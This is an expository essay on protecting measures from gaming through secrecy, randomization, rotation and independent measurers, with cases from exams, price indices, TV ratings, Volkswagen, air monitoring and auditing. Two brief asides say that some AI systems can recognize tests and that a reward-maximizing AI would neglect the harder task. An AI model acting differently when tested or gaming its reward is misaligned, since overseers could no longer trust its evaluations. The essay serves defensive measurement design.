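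Suppose there are $n$ topics and the exam covers $m$ of them. A student receives a penalty $K$ for each topic on the exam that they haven't learned, and learning a topic takes effort $V$. If the choice of topics is secret, the expected penalty for skipping a topic is $(m/n)K$. The student learns every topic if $V$ is below that and none if it is above. If the examiner announces the topics, the student learns those $m$ topics as long as $V$ is less than $K$, and ignores the rest.

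With ten topics, two of them on the exam, and a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for skipping a topic is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. Two students with different costs then behave like this:

| | Learning a topic costs 1 | Learning a topic costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics secret | Learns 10, scores 100% | Learns 0, scores 0% |
| Topics announced | Learns 2, scores 100% | Learns 2, scores 100% |

Secrecy therefore produces more learning when $V < (m/n)K$, and announcing the topics produces more when $(m/n)K < V < K$. If $V > K$, the student learns nothing either way. An examiner who keeps the exam topics secret has to test at least six of the ten, or raise the penalty above 25, to get the second student to learn them all.

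The examiner can also disclose only part of what will be tested, for example by saying that the two topics will come from a list of three. The expected penalty on each of those three is then about 6.7, which is more than 5, so the second student learns three topics instead of two. Lazear notes that the California Highway Patrol did something similar on a holiday weekend in 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one interstate highway.

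In a mixed class, secrecy produces more total learning if more than a fifth of the students are like the first one, but up to four fifths of the class could then learn nothing. Lazear recommends predictable tests for young children and struggling students, and less predictable ones for advanced students.

His model is about motivation, and he says that using a test to gather information would need a different model. For someone protecting an indicator, the scores in the table matter more than the amount learned. When the examiner announces the topics, both students score 100% but each knows only a fifth of the subject. When the topics are secret, both scores are accurate, including the zero. So secrecy can keep an indicator accurate even when it discourages the people being measured. A ministry that wants to both motivate struggling students and measure their learning could announce the topics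 of the exam and give a separate test with secret topics.

The model also shows why a leak is so damaging. If the first student finds out which two topics will be on the exam, they will learn two instead of ten and still score 100%, so the examiner will see no change.

### How people work out what is secret

Lazear's students know all ten topics but not which two will be tested. Secrecy is rarely that complete in practice. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, argues that a secret measure can work if people understand the goal, if they can't easily guess the measure, and if the designers have looked for ways to game it and found some that they can't easily fix. Without a clear goal, people have nothing to work towards. Secrecy also suits a measurer who only wants information, especially one who doesn't have to share the results with the people measured.

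A secret measure usually becomes easier to guess the longer it is used, because each reward reveals something about the formula. A hospital manager who gets a bonus in a year when infections fell, and none in a year when only waiting times improved, can make a good guess at the formula. Frequent feedback makes guessing easier. Manheim adds that the officials who run the system may have their own stake in the results or may take bribes. He therefore prefers to use a secret measure once and then replace it, as examiners do when they write new questions each year. The replacement has to be different enough from the original, and in Texas each year's new questions were too similar to the old ones.

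Manheim also suggests choosing the measure only after people have acted, so that there is nothing to leak. To limit their own discretion, evaluators can publish a list of possible measures beforehand, then later drop some, change their weights, or draw the weights at random. England's health inspectorate, for example, could have told ambulance trusts that it would ignore a trust's response times if too many of them fell just under eight minutes. A trust that altered its recorded times would then have risked losing credit for real improvements as well as false ones.

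One drawback is that an evaluator who has already seen the results can pick the measures that favour a friend or justify a decision made on other grounds. Manheim suggests explaining the process in advance and letting an uninvolved third party choose the measures. It would be safer still to decide beforehand on the rule for dropping a measure, as in the ambulance example, although this makes the choice easier to predict. Another drawback is that people wait longer to learn how they did, which weakens the incentive.

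### Price samples

Statistical offices have kept parts of their price samples secret while publishing most of their methods. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) released its guidance for people who collect prices in shops after someone requested it, but blacked out the names of businesses and specific products. It hid the businesses' names because it had promised them confidentiality. It hid the products because a large retailer that knew which products were sampled could change their prices to move the consumer price index, then offset the changes on similar products outside the sample.

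A retailer might have a reason to try to move the index, because it affects business rates, some rents, pensions, benefits, government bonds and interest rates. ONS gave no example of a retailer doing this, and a single shop could hardly move an index that uses about 150,000 local price quotes a month. A national chain might have more effect. The secrecy is also incomplete, because ONS writes to businesses to ask for their cooperation, and a shop manager could watch which shelves the price collector visits. Still, the public loses little from the secrecy, since it can read how ONS chooses locations, shops and products.

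In Argentina in 2006, Guillermo Moreno, a senior government official who became secretary of domestic commerce, pressed the national statistics office for data protected by statistical secrecy. He had a particular need to know who was supplying prices and which brands the office was tracking, according to the appeal ruling in his case, as reported by Cholila Online (2025). La Voz reported when the trial began that prosecutors alleged he had told the director of the price index, Graciela Bevacqua, to name the shops so that he could "visit" them. She allegedly refused, citing the statistics law, and he replaced her.

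A court gave Moreno a three-year suspended sentence in 2024 for abuse of authority and destruction of public records. La Voz reports that an appeal court upheld it by a majority in 2025. If the prosecutors' account is right, the secrecy law gave Bevacqua grounds to refuse but did not protect her job, and the conviction came 18 years too late to protect the index.

### Television panels in India

The sample behind India's television ratings is much easier to corrupt. The Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC) uses meters to record what a panel of homes watches, and advertisers use the results to decide where to spend. Newslaundry's *How TV ratings are ‘fixed’* (2018) cites a forecast of $5 billion for that year's television advertising market. BARC keeps the homes' identities confidential to prevent tampering.

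People seem to have found the homes repeatedly. In 2016, BARC penalized three news channels that it suspected of bribing panel members, according to Newslaundry (2016). In early 2018, its investigators took action against suspected panel tampering in Karnataka and then in Telangana, where Business Standard reported that police had detained suspects. That April, a complaint accused an employee of the contractor Hansa Research of leaking the addresses. According to ThePrint, Mumbai's police commissioner alleged in 2020 that Hansa employees had shared panel data with channels and that some households were taking money to leave a particular channel on.

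The sums in the 2020 case were small. MediaNews4U reports that a Hansa manager admitted receiving 5,000 rupees in commission for distributing 1,000 rupees among five homes, which were supposed to watch one channel for two hours a day. Mumbai had about 2,000 meters. If 20 metered homes would normally be watching the channel, five more would raise its measured audience in the city by 25%.

The secret is also harder to keep when more people know it. BARC doesn't do its own fieldwork, so outside staff visit the homes. If 100 fieldworkers each have an independent 1% chance of selling addresses in a given year, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The household also knows, as does any visitor who notices the meter.

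BestMediaInfo concludes that this opening will always remain, so BARC also checks all channels' viewing data for statistical outliers and applies stricter rules to channels it has confirmed tried to tamper with the panel. A larger panel would also help, because a bribe to five homes in a panel four times the size would have about a quarter of the effect. In a submission to the regulator, BARC India (2019) described tampering as a problem of the past 10 to 15 years and said it was exploring viewing data sent back by set-top boxes, which could make the panel four or five times as large.

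### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen could cheat on the American emissions test without a leak because the test followed a published procedure. According to the violation notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the car's software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Together these readings matched the official test closely enough for the software to recognize it.

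EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen's software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States from model years 2009 to 2016. The laboratory results were accurate, so an audit of the records would have found nothing wrong.

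Regulators' routine checks had missed the problem. It came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) drove them on routes chosen to cover varied driving conditions. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. According to WVU Today (2015), one emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxides the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times.

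The road test worked because the software could not tell it from ordinary driving. That kind of protection lasts longer than a secret question. A manufacturer that knows inspectors may test its cars in normal traffic can still pass only by making them cleaner in normal traffic, unless the software can detect the measuring equipment itself. (Some AI systems can also recognize tests, sometimes from much subtler clues.)

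A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it might test any vehicle in conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet in normal use, according to Fortune (2015). The agency would not describe the new tests to carmakers. "They don't need to know," said Chris Grundler, the official in charge, as quoted in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal* (Cook, 2015).

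Regulators have good reason to keep a standard test as well, because they have to repeat the same test precisely to compare cars fairly. The University of Michigan's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen* points out that this repeatability let the software cheat. Traffic, weather and hills all affect a road test, so a car that is 20% over the limit on one drive may be legal, but those conditions wouldn't explain a car that is 15 times over the limit. A regulator can therefore use the standard test to decide which cars pass and an unannounced, rougher test to look for large discrepancies, though the rougher test will miss small-scale gaming.

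### Fairness and dishonest measurers

People reasonably object to losing a bonus or a job under rules they couldn't see. The objection is much stronger against hiding what counts than against hiding what will be sampled. A teacher who knows the whole syllabus has little reason to complain about not knowing this year's questions, but one who doesn't know whether music counts at all has a real grievance and no reason to teach it well. Hiding what counts is therefore unfair, and it also makes the measure less effective because it violates Manheim's condition that people understand the goal.

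Public bodies may also have a legal duty to disclose. UK law let the Office for National Statistics (ONS) withhold product names because disclosure could harm the economy, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighed the public interest in openness. ONS relied partly on having released the rest of the guidance. An office that withheld everything would find it harder to make that argument.

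The most serious objection to secrecy is that it also protects dishonest measurers. Outsiders who don't know the sample can't tell whether an official has replaced expensive shops with cheap ones. Officials can also favor secrecy because it raises revenue, even when it makes people less honest. In a tax version of Lazear's model, a taxpayer owes 5 on each of ten items, and the authority audits two and collects 10 for each false one it finds. If the choice is secret, the taxpayer cheats on everything and pays 20. If the authority announces the two items, the taxpayer reports those honestly, cheats on the other eight, and pays 10.

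Computer security specialists have argued about this problem for much longer. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace their usual answer to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but see a danger in relying on it, because outsiders can't find the flaws while a determined attacker still might. In a modern cipher the method is public and the only secret is a key, which the users can replace.

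### What to publish

The questions, sampled shops or test dates can play the role of the key. An office that wants to keep them secret can publish nearly everything else:

- Before measuring, it publishes what the indicator is supposed to show, everything that could come up, how it draws the sample, and any rule for discarding results.
- It names the custodian who holds the secret items and says how many people have access to them. An outside reviewer who gains nothing from the result can inspect them and hear appeals.
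- It publishes results late enough, and in broad enough groups, that nobody can work out the items from them. A monthly price index can't wait, so there the office has to rely on grouping.
- It releases old items once it has stopped using them, provided that the new ones are different enough.

The office can also prove that it didn't change the items after seeing the results. Before measuring, it puts the list of items and a long random number in a file and publishes the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the file but practically impossible to reverse. When the office later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. A match shows that the list is unchanged, but the reviewer still has to check that the office chose it honestly.

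Some secrets will leak anyway, so the office should prepare a spare set of items in advance. If it has already tried the spare set alongside the main one, it can switch after a leak and still track the trend.

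## Rotating and randomizing what is measured

Many examiners replace their questions every year, on a schedule or at random, so that nobody benefits for long from knowing the old ones. An office that switches to its spare questions after a leak is doing the same thing in an emergency. The technique also works for choosing which indicators count toward a hospital's rating or which roads get police checkpoints.

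In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to stop candidates for the civil service from knowing which part of the field their examiners would test. He expected this to get the most work out of them by "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, made a similar proposal for England's star ratings. In the first two years of the ratings, managers knew the government's priorities but not exactly how it would assess them. The health inspectorate then took over and began publishing the list of targets during the year they applied to, and some people wanted the full formula before the year began.

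Bevan and Hood thought so much openness would invite gaming. They suggested making it harder for managers to predict who would assess them and how much each target would count. Their example of gaming was a Soviet nail factory, probably apocryphal, that made only enormous nails because its target was set in tonnes. A manager who didn't know whether the planners would weigh the nails or count them would have had a reason to make small ones too.

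They wanted only part of the assessment to be random, because managers who can predict nothing may treat their rating as a lottery and stop planning. An announced assessment also makes an organization examine itself closely beforehand. There was little time to try the idea, since the last star ratings, as Bevan and Hood later noted, came out in July 2005, sixteen months after the proposal.

### What can change

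| What changes | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Examiners write new questions each year | Someone has to work out whether the new ones are harder |
| Indicators | A ministry measures infections one year and waiting times the next | Neither series has a figure for every year |
| Places | Police move a checkpoint among several roads | There are fewer readings from each place |
| Times | An air sampler runs on randomly chosen days | Staff have to be available at short notice |
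| Weights | A draw decides whether infections or waiting times count for more | Luck affects who gets the reward |

Changing the weights does the least harm to the statistics, because the ministry still measures every indicator every year and can compare each one with earlier years. Measuring everything annually also makes this the most expensive option.

Rotating indicators doesn't guarantee that managers can't predict them. If infections count in odd years and waiting times in even years, a manager knows what to neglect and when. A random draw has the same problem if the ministry announces the result in January and pays out in December. The draw has to happen when it is too late for anyone to change the work being measured.

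### How a coin toss can balance effort

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when uncertainty about the weights helps. In their model, an employer pays a worker for two tasks. One task is slightly easier for the worker, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer commits to tossing a coin to decide which task earns the higher rate. Before the toss, the worker chooses how much of each task to do.

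In a simplified case, a hospital manager has a budget of 12. Each unit of task A costs 1 and each unit of task B costs 1.2. The ministry will pay 3 per unit for one task and 1 per unit for the other, and the coin decides which. The last column gives the certain payment that a cautious manager would value as much as the gamble. A cautious manager here has logarithmic utility, so halving their pay hurts as much as doubling it helps.

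| Manager's choice | Pay if A earns 3 | Pay if B earns 3 | Average | Worth to a cautious manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units of A, no B | 36 | 12 | 24 | 20.8 |
| 5.45 units of each | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 7.7 units of A, 3.6 of B | 26.7 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 22.2 |

A risk-neutral manager, who cares only about the average, does only A and collects 24. An AI system trained purely to maximize its average reward would do the same. The cautious manager prefers equal effort to doing only A, but likes the third option best. That option is a partial hedge, because the manager gives up some average pay to avoid the worst outcome but still puts more effort into the easier task.

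(Lazear's students did not need to be cautious for secrecy to work on them, because learning one topic did not use up the budget for another.)

The stakes of the toss matter as well. If the rates are 2.2 and 1.8, even the cautious manager does only A. If they are 4 and 0, the cautious manager does 6 units of A and 5 of B. The model gives a formula for the gap between the two efforts when the worker does some of each:

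$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how many times as hard the harder task is as the easier one, $\beta$ is the higher pay rate, $k$ is the lower rate as a fraction of the higher one, and $r$ measures risk aversion. (The model's utility function differs from the example's, so the numbers would differ.) Each doubling of $r$ halves the gap but never closes it. The worker does some of both tasks only if $k$ is below $1/\lambda$.

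### When the coin toss is worth its cost

Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme beats the coin toss unless three conditions hold: the worker knows something about the tasks that the employer doesn't, the worker is cautious enough, and the employer cares enough about getting some of both tasks done.

The first condition matters because a ministry that knew B took a manager 1.2 times as much effort as A could announce rates of 2 for A and 2.4 for B. The manager would then earn 24 however they divided their 12 units of effort, so they would lose nothing by working on both tasks. But at those rates, a manager who found B easier would do 12 units of B, earn 28.8 and ignore A. Offering a second contract with the rates reversed and letting managers choose wouldn't help, because each would pick the contract that paid more for the task they already found easier. Ederer and colleagues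 show that no menu of published rates of this kind gets both types of manager to work on both tasks.

As for the third condition, balanced effort costs the ministry money. With published rates of 2 and 2, the cautious manager would do only A and earn a certain 24. The coin toss is worth 22.2 to the same manager, so the ministry has to add a fixed payment of about 1.8. Average pay is then 24.4, and the manager does 7.9 units of A and 3.4 of B, or 11.3 in all instead of 12. The ministry therefore pays more for less total work. In the model, this can be worthwhile only if an extra unit of the neglected task is worth more than $\lambda$ extra units of the favoured one, and even then it may not be.

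A manager who loses a bonus on a coin toss will call the outcome unfair. Manheim warns that an unfair metric can undermine trust even when it achieves its narrow purpose.

In this example, the ministry could improve on the coin toss by announcing that it will always pay 3 for whichever task the manager does less of and 1 for the other. Doing only A would then earn 12, and equal effort would earn 21.8, so even a risk-neutral manager would balance the two. Ederer and colleagues accept that if employers could use any pay formula, a published one could replace the coin toss and cost less. They limit their model to simple rates per unit because complicated formulas are hard to understand. A rule that rewards the weaker result is fairly easy to understand, but when results depend partly on luck, it will often punish managers for bad luck.

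Randomization has a clearer advantage when an employer can't afford to measure everything. If a job has twenty tasks and the employer can afford to check only three, choosing the three at random after the work is done means workers can't safely neglect any of the twenty. A rule based on the weakest result would require measuring them all.

Random selection, like secrecy, protects the indicator even when it fails to change anyone's behaviour. Suppose 1,000 risk-neutral hospital managers all do 12 units of A and no B, and the ministry measures one randomly chosen task at each hospital. About half the readings will be 12 and half will be 0, so their average will be close to 6, the correct average for the two tasks. A ministry that always measured A would report 12.

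### Air quality on unmonitored days

Some of the best evidence on predictable measurement comes from American air monitoring. To save money, the EPA has let many sites sample particle pollution only one day in six, on a calendar that it used to publish before the year began. In 1993 the agency estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year to run on this schedule and $41,000 to run every day. A county that breaks the national limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money.

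In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used daily satellite readings as a held-out measure. Near 1,193 sites where ground monitors ran every sixth day, the satellite detected 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days than on monitored ones between 2001 and 2013, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

Very little else runs on a six-day cycle, so gaming is the most likely explanation, and Zou's other comparisons make it more likely still. Sites that sampled every day showed no gap. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% before closure and disappeared afterward, even though the six-day calendar continued. There was also no gap around monitors for hazardous pollutants that mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limit to enforce.

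The gaming was more concentrated than the average suggests. The gap exceeded 7% after months when fine-particle pollution was above the annual limit, and there was no gap after months with clean air. Monitors were therefore least reliable when their results mattered most. The closures also indicate that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days without making up for it on other days, so pollution on unmonitored days is probably close to normal.

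Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. On monitored days, they were about 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less. The extra warnings make up only about 100 of the 6,232 in Zou's data, so they can't explain much of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which often run well below capacity and can shift production between days.

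Sites that sampled every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that more frequent monitoring could provide much of the benefit of randomization. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later estimated that from 2014 to 2020 pollution was about 9% higher when every-third-day monitors were off, and about 4% higher when daily monitors were off. Its result for every-sixth-day monitors was inconclusive.

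Zou compared scheduled monitoring days with other days, while the Inspector General's staff compared days when a monitor ran with days when it didn't. A daily monitor has no scheduled days off, so the schedule can't explain the 4%. Officials may have arranged maintenance for days when they expected dirty air, but a wildfire could also have polluted the air and disabled the monitor. The report found no malicious behaviour at any specific site. Zou's design is therefore better evidence about predictable schedules, and the later analysis is mainly a warning about missing data.

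The EPA has since stopped publishing the calendar, a change it completed in December 2024. This should help with factories, but state and local agencies still receive the calendar, and Zou's results on warnings suggest some of them have used it. The monitors also still run on a regular cycle, so anyone who learns one sampling day can work out the rest. The agency chose a regular cycle because a technician has to collect each filter on site, which makes random days expensive. Zou considers drawing up a random calendar in advance, but doubts it would stay hidden from local polluters.

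Continuous monitors have no sampling schedule for polluters to exploit. The share of sites that sample intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. But polluters can still game a continuous monitor if they see its readings quickly enough. In 2017, Texas regulators gave a company data at five-minute intervals, and a news organization reported allegations that the company used the data to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor.

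### Checkpoints, fish sellers and test questions

Zou's study shows the harm from a predictable schedule but doesn't test an unpredictable one. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, ran a randomized trial of checkpoints for drunk drivers in Rajasthan, India. Officers at some police stations kept the checkpoint at the single best location, while officers at others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. The researchers found that drivers learned where the police were and changed their behaviour.

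The theory of policing also offers an argument for announcing who will be checked instead of choosing at random. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) imagine 100 citizens, half of whom will commit a crime unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of escaping, so all 50 potential criminals commit a crime. Suppose instead that half the citizens, including half the potential criminals, have brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check everyone who does. Then only the 25 potential criminals without brown eyes commit a crime, half as many as before.

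An announced crackdown on one group works only if people can't move from the watched group to the unwatched one. People can't easily change their eye colour, but drunk drivers can take another road, which may be why fixed checkpoints failed in Rajasthan. An announced crackdown is also useless as a measurement, like an exam on announced topics. The police would find no crime among the people they checked, when the true rate across both groups was 25%. Random checks would leave more crime, about 50%, but would measure it correctly.

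In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2021) randomized how inspectors visited market vendors in Chile who were selling fish illegally, then sent mystery shoppers to check what the vendors were really selling. Visits were less effective when they followed a predictable schedule. They were also less effective when they were frequent, because vendors learned from them how to get around the rules. In Zou's data, by contrast, sampling more often seemed to reduce gaming. This may be because an extra sampling day leaves a factory fewer days to pollute unobserved, while an extra visit gives a vendor more practice at dealing with inspectors. Someone with money for more checks should consider varying them more as well.

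For exams, the nearest evidence comes from tests that rotated their content too little. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, examined individual questions from mathematics and English tests in three American states. The tests repeatedly covered a small number of the skills in each state's standards and consistently left others out. Students did better on questions about skills that had made up more of the test in earlier years. Teachers may have considered those skills important anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were following the test. But it shows why new questions are not enough if they keep covering the same topics, which was also a weakness of the Texas test.

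### The dip after a test changes

Ofqual discounted the early gains on England's reformed GCSEs because scores tend to fall after a test changes, then recover. The first results could be too low because students don't yet know the format. But scores could also fall because the old ones were inflated, in which case the first results may be the most accurate in years.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large American school district that had changed its test. Third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year after the change, but had recovered four years later. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of students, and scores on it had dropped to about the level of the first scores on the new test. If students had learned more mathematics in those four years, their scores on the old test should not have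 fallen. It looks much more as if teachers had switched from preparing students for the old test to preparing them for the new one.

An office can estimate how much of a dip in scores comes from unfamiliarity with a new format by giving a random group of students an hour's practice with it, using content from outside the test. If they score much higher than everyone else, the first results are too low. The rest of the dip is more likely to come from inflation in the old scores.

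### Joining the old series to the new

People who follow an indicator over time want a continuous series, so when the questions change, statisticians link the old results to the new ones. They usually ask both sets of questions in the same year and add the difference between the results to the new series. If the old results are inflated by then, this carries the inflation into the new series.

Suppose the average on the old set rises from 60 to 66, and 2 points of the gain are real while 4 come from gaming. In the overlap year, the same students average 58 on the new set, which nobody has been able to game yet. The office concludes that the new set is 8 points harder and adds 8 to every later result. The linked series then starts at 66, which still includes the 4 points from gaming.

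| | Base year | Overlap year |
|---|---|---|
| Old set, as reported | 60 | 66 |
| Old set, without gaming | 60 | 62 |
| New set | 56 if anyone had used it | 58 |
| New set plus 8 | 64 | 66 |
| New set plus 4 | 60 | 62 |

The new set is only 4 points harder. If the office leaves the series unlinked, the public sees a fall from 66 to 58 even though students improved by 2 points. If it links the series by adding 8 points, it restores the inflation that rotation removed, and the error accumulates if the same thing happens with each new set. After three rounds of 2 real points and 4 false ones, the series stands at 78 when it should be at 66.

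The remedy is to link the old and new series through questions that nobody has had a reason or an opportunity to game. Ideally, the office writes the new set early, gives it to a sample of students in the base year and then locks it away. Students would average 56 on it in the base year and 58 in the overlap year, so the office would know that the real gain was 2 points. Few offices prepare a whole test that far ahead, but an office can keep a smaller block of questions secure, use them in both years, and put all the results on one scale with item response theory. If students do 2 points better on that scale, the new series should start at 62.

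These common items belong in a held-out test, such as England's National Reference Test, because students who see them in an exam that counts will remember them and teachers will find out what they are. The items should cover the same subject matter as the main test, and students should take them under the same conditions each time. Statisticians can also drop from the link any common item that has become easier much faster than the rest.

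That check can detect a single leaked question but not a leaked block. If students have seen every question in a block, the questions all become easier together, which looks the same as learning. A second block, kept by different people and given to a different random sample, offers some protection. If one block shows a gain of 6 points and the other a gain of 2, the office has reason to suspect a leak.

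Even with secure items, each link between tests is estimated from a sample and so has its own error. If the standard error of each link is half a point and the errors are independent, the combined standard error after nine links is $\sqrt{9} \times 0.5 = 1.5$ points. An office that changes its test every year and links each one to the last will therefore compare the latest result with the first less and less precisely. It can avoid most of this added error by linking each new test directly to the same long-lived secure block, for as long as the block stays secret and its content stays relevant. The exam that determines rewards can then change completely every year, since the long-term trend no longer depends on it.

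## Placing measurement in independent hands

A secure set of questions, a secret price sample or a random draw of hospital tasks protects a trend only if the people in charge of it have nothing to gain from the results. Governments therefore often give measurement to a body that ministers don't run, such as a statistical office with its own founding law. That law may offer little protection, though, if a minister can still fire the head of the office over an unfavorable number.

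*Strengthening the institutions* (Pagel, McKee and Flynn, 2025) compared British public bodies by their legal basis, appointments, accountability, priorities, funding and freedom to publish. It found a "hotchpotch" of arrangements. Ministers appoint almost all the leaders and control most of the money. To judge whether a particular indicator is safe, it helps to ask who controls each step in producing the published number.

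### Who controls each step

| Who does this? | What can go wrong if it is someone the figure judges | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Appoints and dismisses the head | The head softens bad news to keep the job | A fixed term, and legal limits on the reasons for dismissal |
| Chooses the methods | A new definition improves the result | Changes announced before anyone knows their effect |
| Sees figures early | Officials trade on them, prepare excuses or press for changes | A short public list of names, or no early access |
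| Sets release dates | Bad figures come out after the election | A calendar published months ahead |
| Pays | A budget cut punishes the office or starves it | Money from someone other than the people measured |
| Controls the source data | The office honestly publishes false numbers | Data that the office collects or rechecks itself |

Britain offers unusually good evidence on early access to statistics. Until July 2017, ministers and their advisers could see many economic figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) 24 hours before the public. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) found that 10 or 11 people had early access to the GDP figures in 2006 and around 50 had it by 2015.

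Kurov and his co-authors then looked at the pound-dollar exchange rate. For three of the four ONS releases that moved it, the pound started moving in the right direction about half an hour before publication. This early drift made up about 42% of the total price change. Officials had had the numbers for a day, so it is slightly odd that the trading started so late. But the drift shrank significantly once early access ended, even though the releases were the same, so leaks are the most likely explanation.

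In *Ending Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics Produced by ONS*, Pullinger (2017), the head of the UK statistical service, describes how he had already tried the milder remedy of reducing the number of people with early access and the time they had. He was more worried about public trust than about currency traders. A minister who sees a bad figure a day early has time to arrange a distracting announcement or, in a weaker system, to pressure whoever can still change the figure. According to Kurov and colleagues, officials in at least eight other countries, including the United States, Canada and Germany, still had early access in 2020.

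Release dates are harder to judge, because an office can have good reasons to change them. After early access ended, the Office for National Statistics reconsidered whether to publish employment figures on the day of Prime Minister's Questions, since members of parliament might argue about the figures before they had understood them. People across government had raised the matter. Changing the date seems harmless if the office makes the decision and announces it well ahead, but not if a minister can postpone an awkward release at short notice.

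### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomized trial in western India tested what happens when the people being measured stop choosing and paying the measurer. Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year. Under the scheme's strict rules, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

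Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
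3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If all 15 were in the scheme, a team that fell from the top pay band to the bottom would have lost $15 \times 17{,}500 = 262{,}500$ rupees, about eleven times the ordinary price of an audit. A plant that wanted a false report would therefore have had to offer the team much more than before.

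Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat visits found 59% over it. Auditors also reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the repeat readings should have clustered there too.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules wrongly passed about 29% of readings. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that couldn't choose or pay them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

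The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and her colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also argue, plausibly, that the changes depend on each other. A well-paid auditor could still take side payments if there were no repeat visits, and even an incorruptible one might not be able to afford the laboratory work if the fee were too low.

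Managers at plants under both sets of rules still knew the date of each audit in advance. They could run the filters that day and switch them off afterwards, and an honest auditor would then correctly record a day that wasn't typical. This could be detected from the unannounced repeat visits but not from the auditors' own readings.

### Automatic air monitors in China

The Gujarat reform gave the people taking measurements better incentives, whereas China removed local officials from the step where they could change the numbers. City leaders' promotions depended partly on air quality, but local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. The bureaus could leave out the worst hours or report a lower figure. In stages up to 2014, the central government had monitoring stations send real-time readings to it and to the public.

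*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the day each city switched, allowing for season and weather. Reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 35% of the average level after the switch, even though the instruments measuring it stayed the same. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from monitors at US consulates didn't jump.

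Of 74 cities with enough data to examine separately, 33 showed a statistically significant rise. The rises tended to be larger in poorer cities and in dirtier ones. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. This pattern fits the officials' incentives, because the central government judged them on an index that PM10 almost always determined.

The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that waited until the deadline to switch. Officials in cities that switched earlier chose their own date, and might have picked one that hid their earlier underreporting. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main result and found that it held when they modelled the weather differently.

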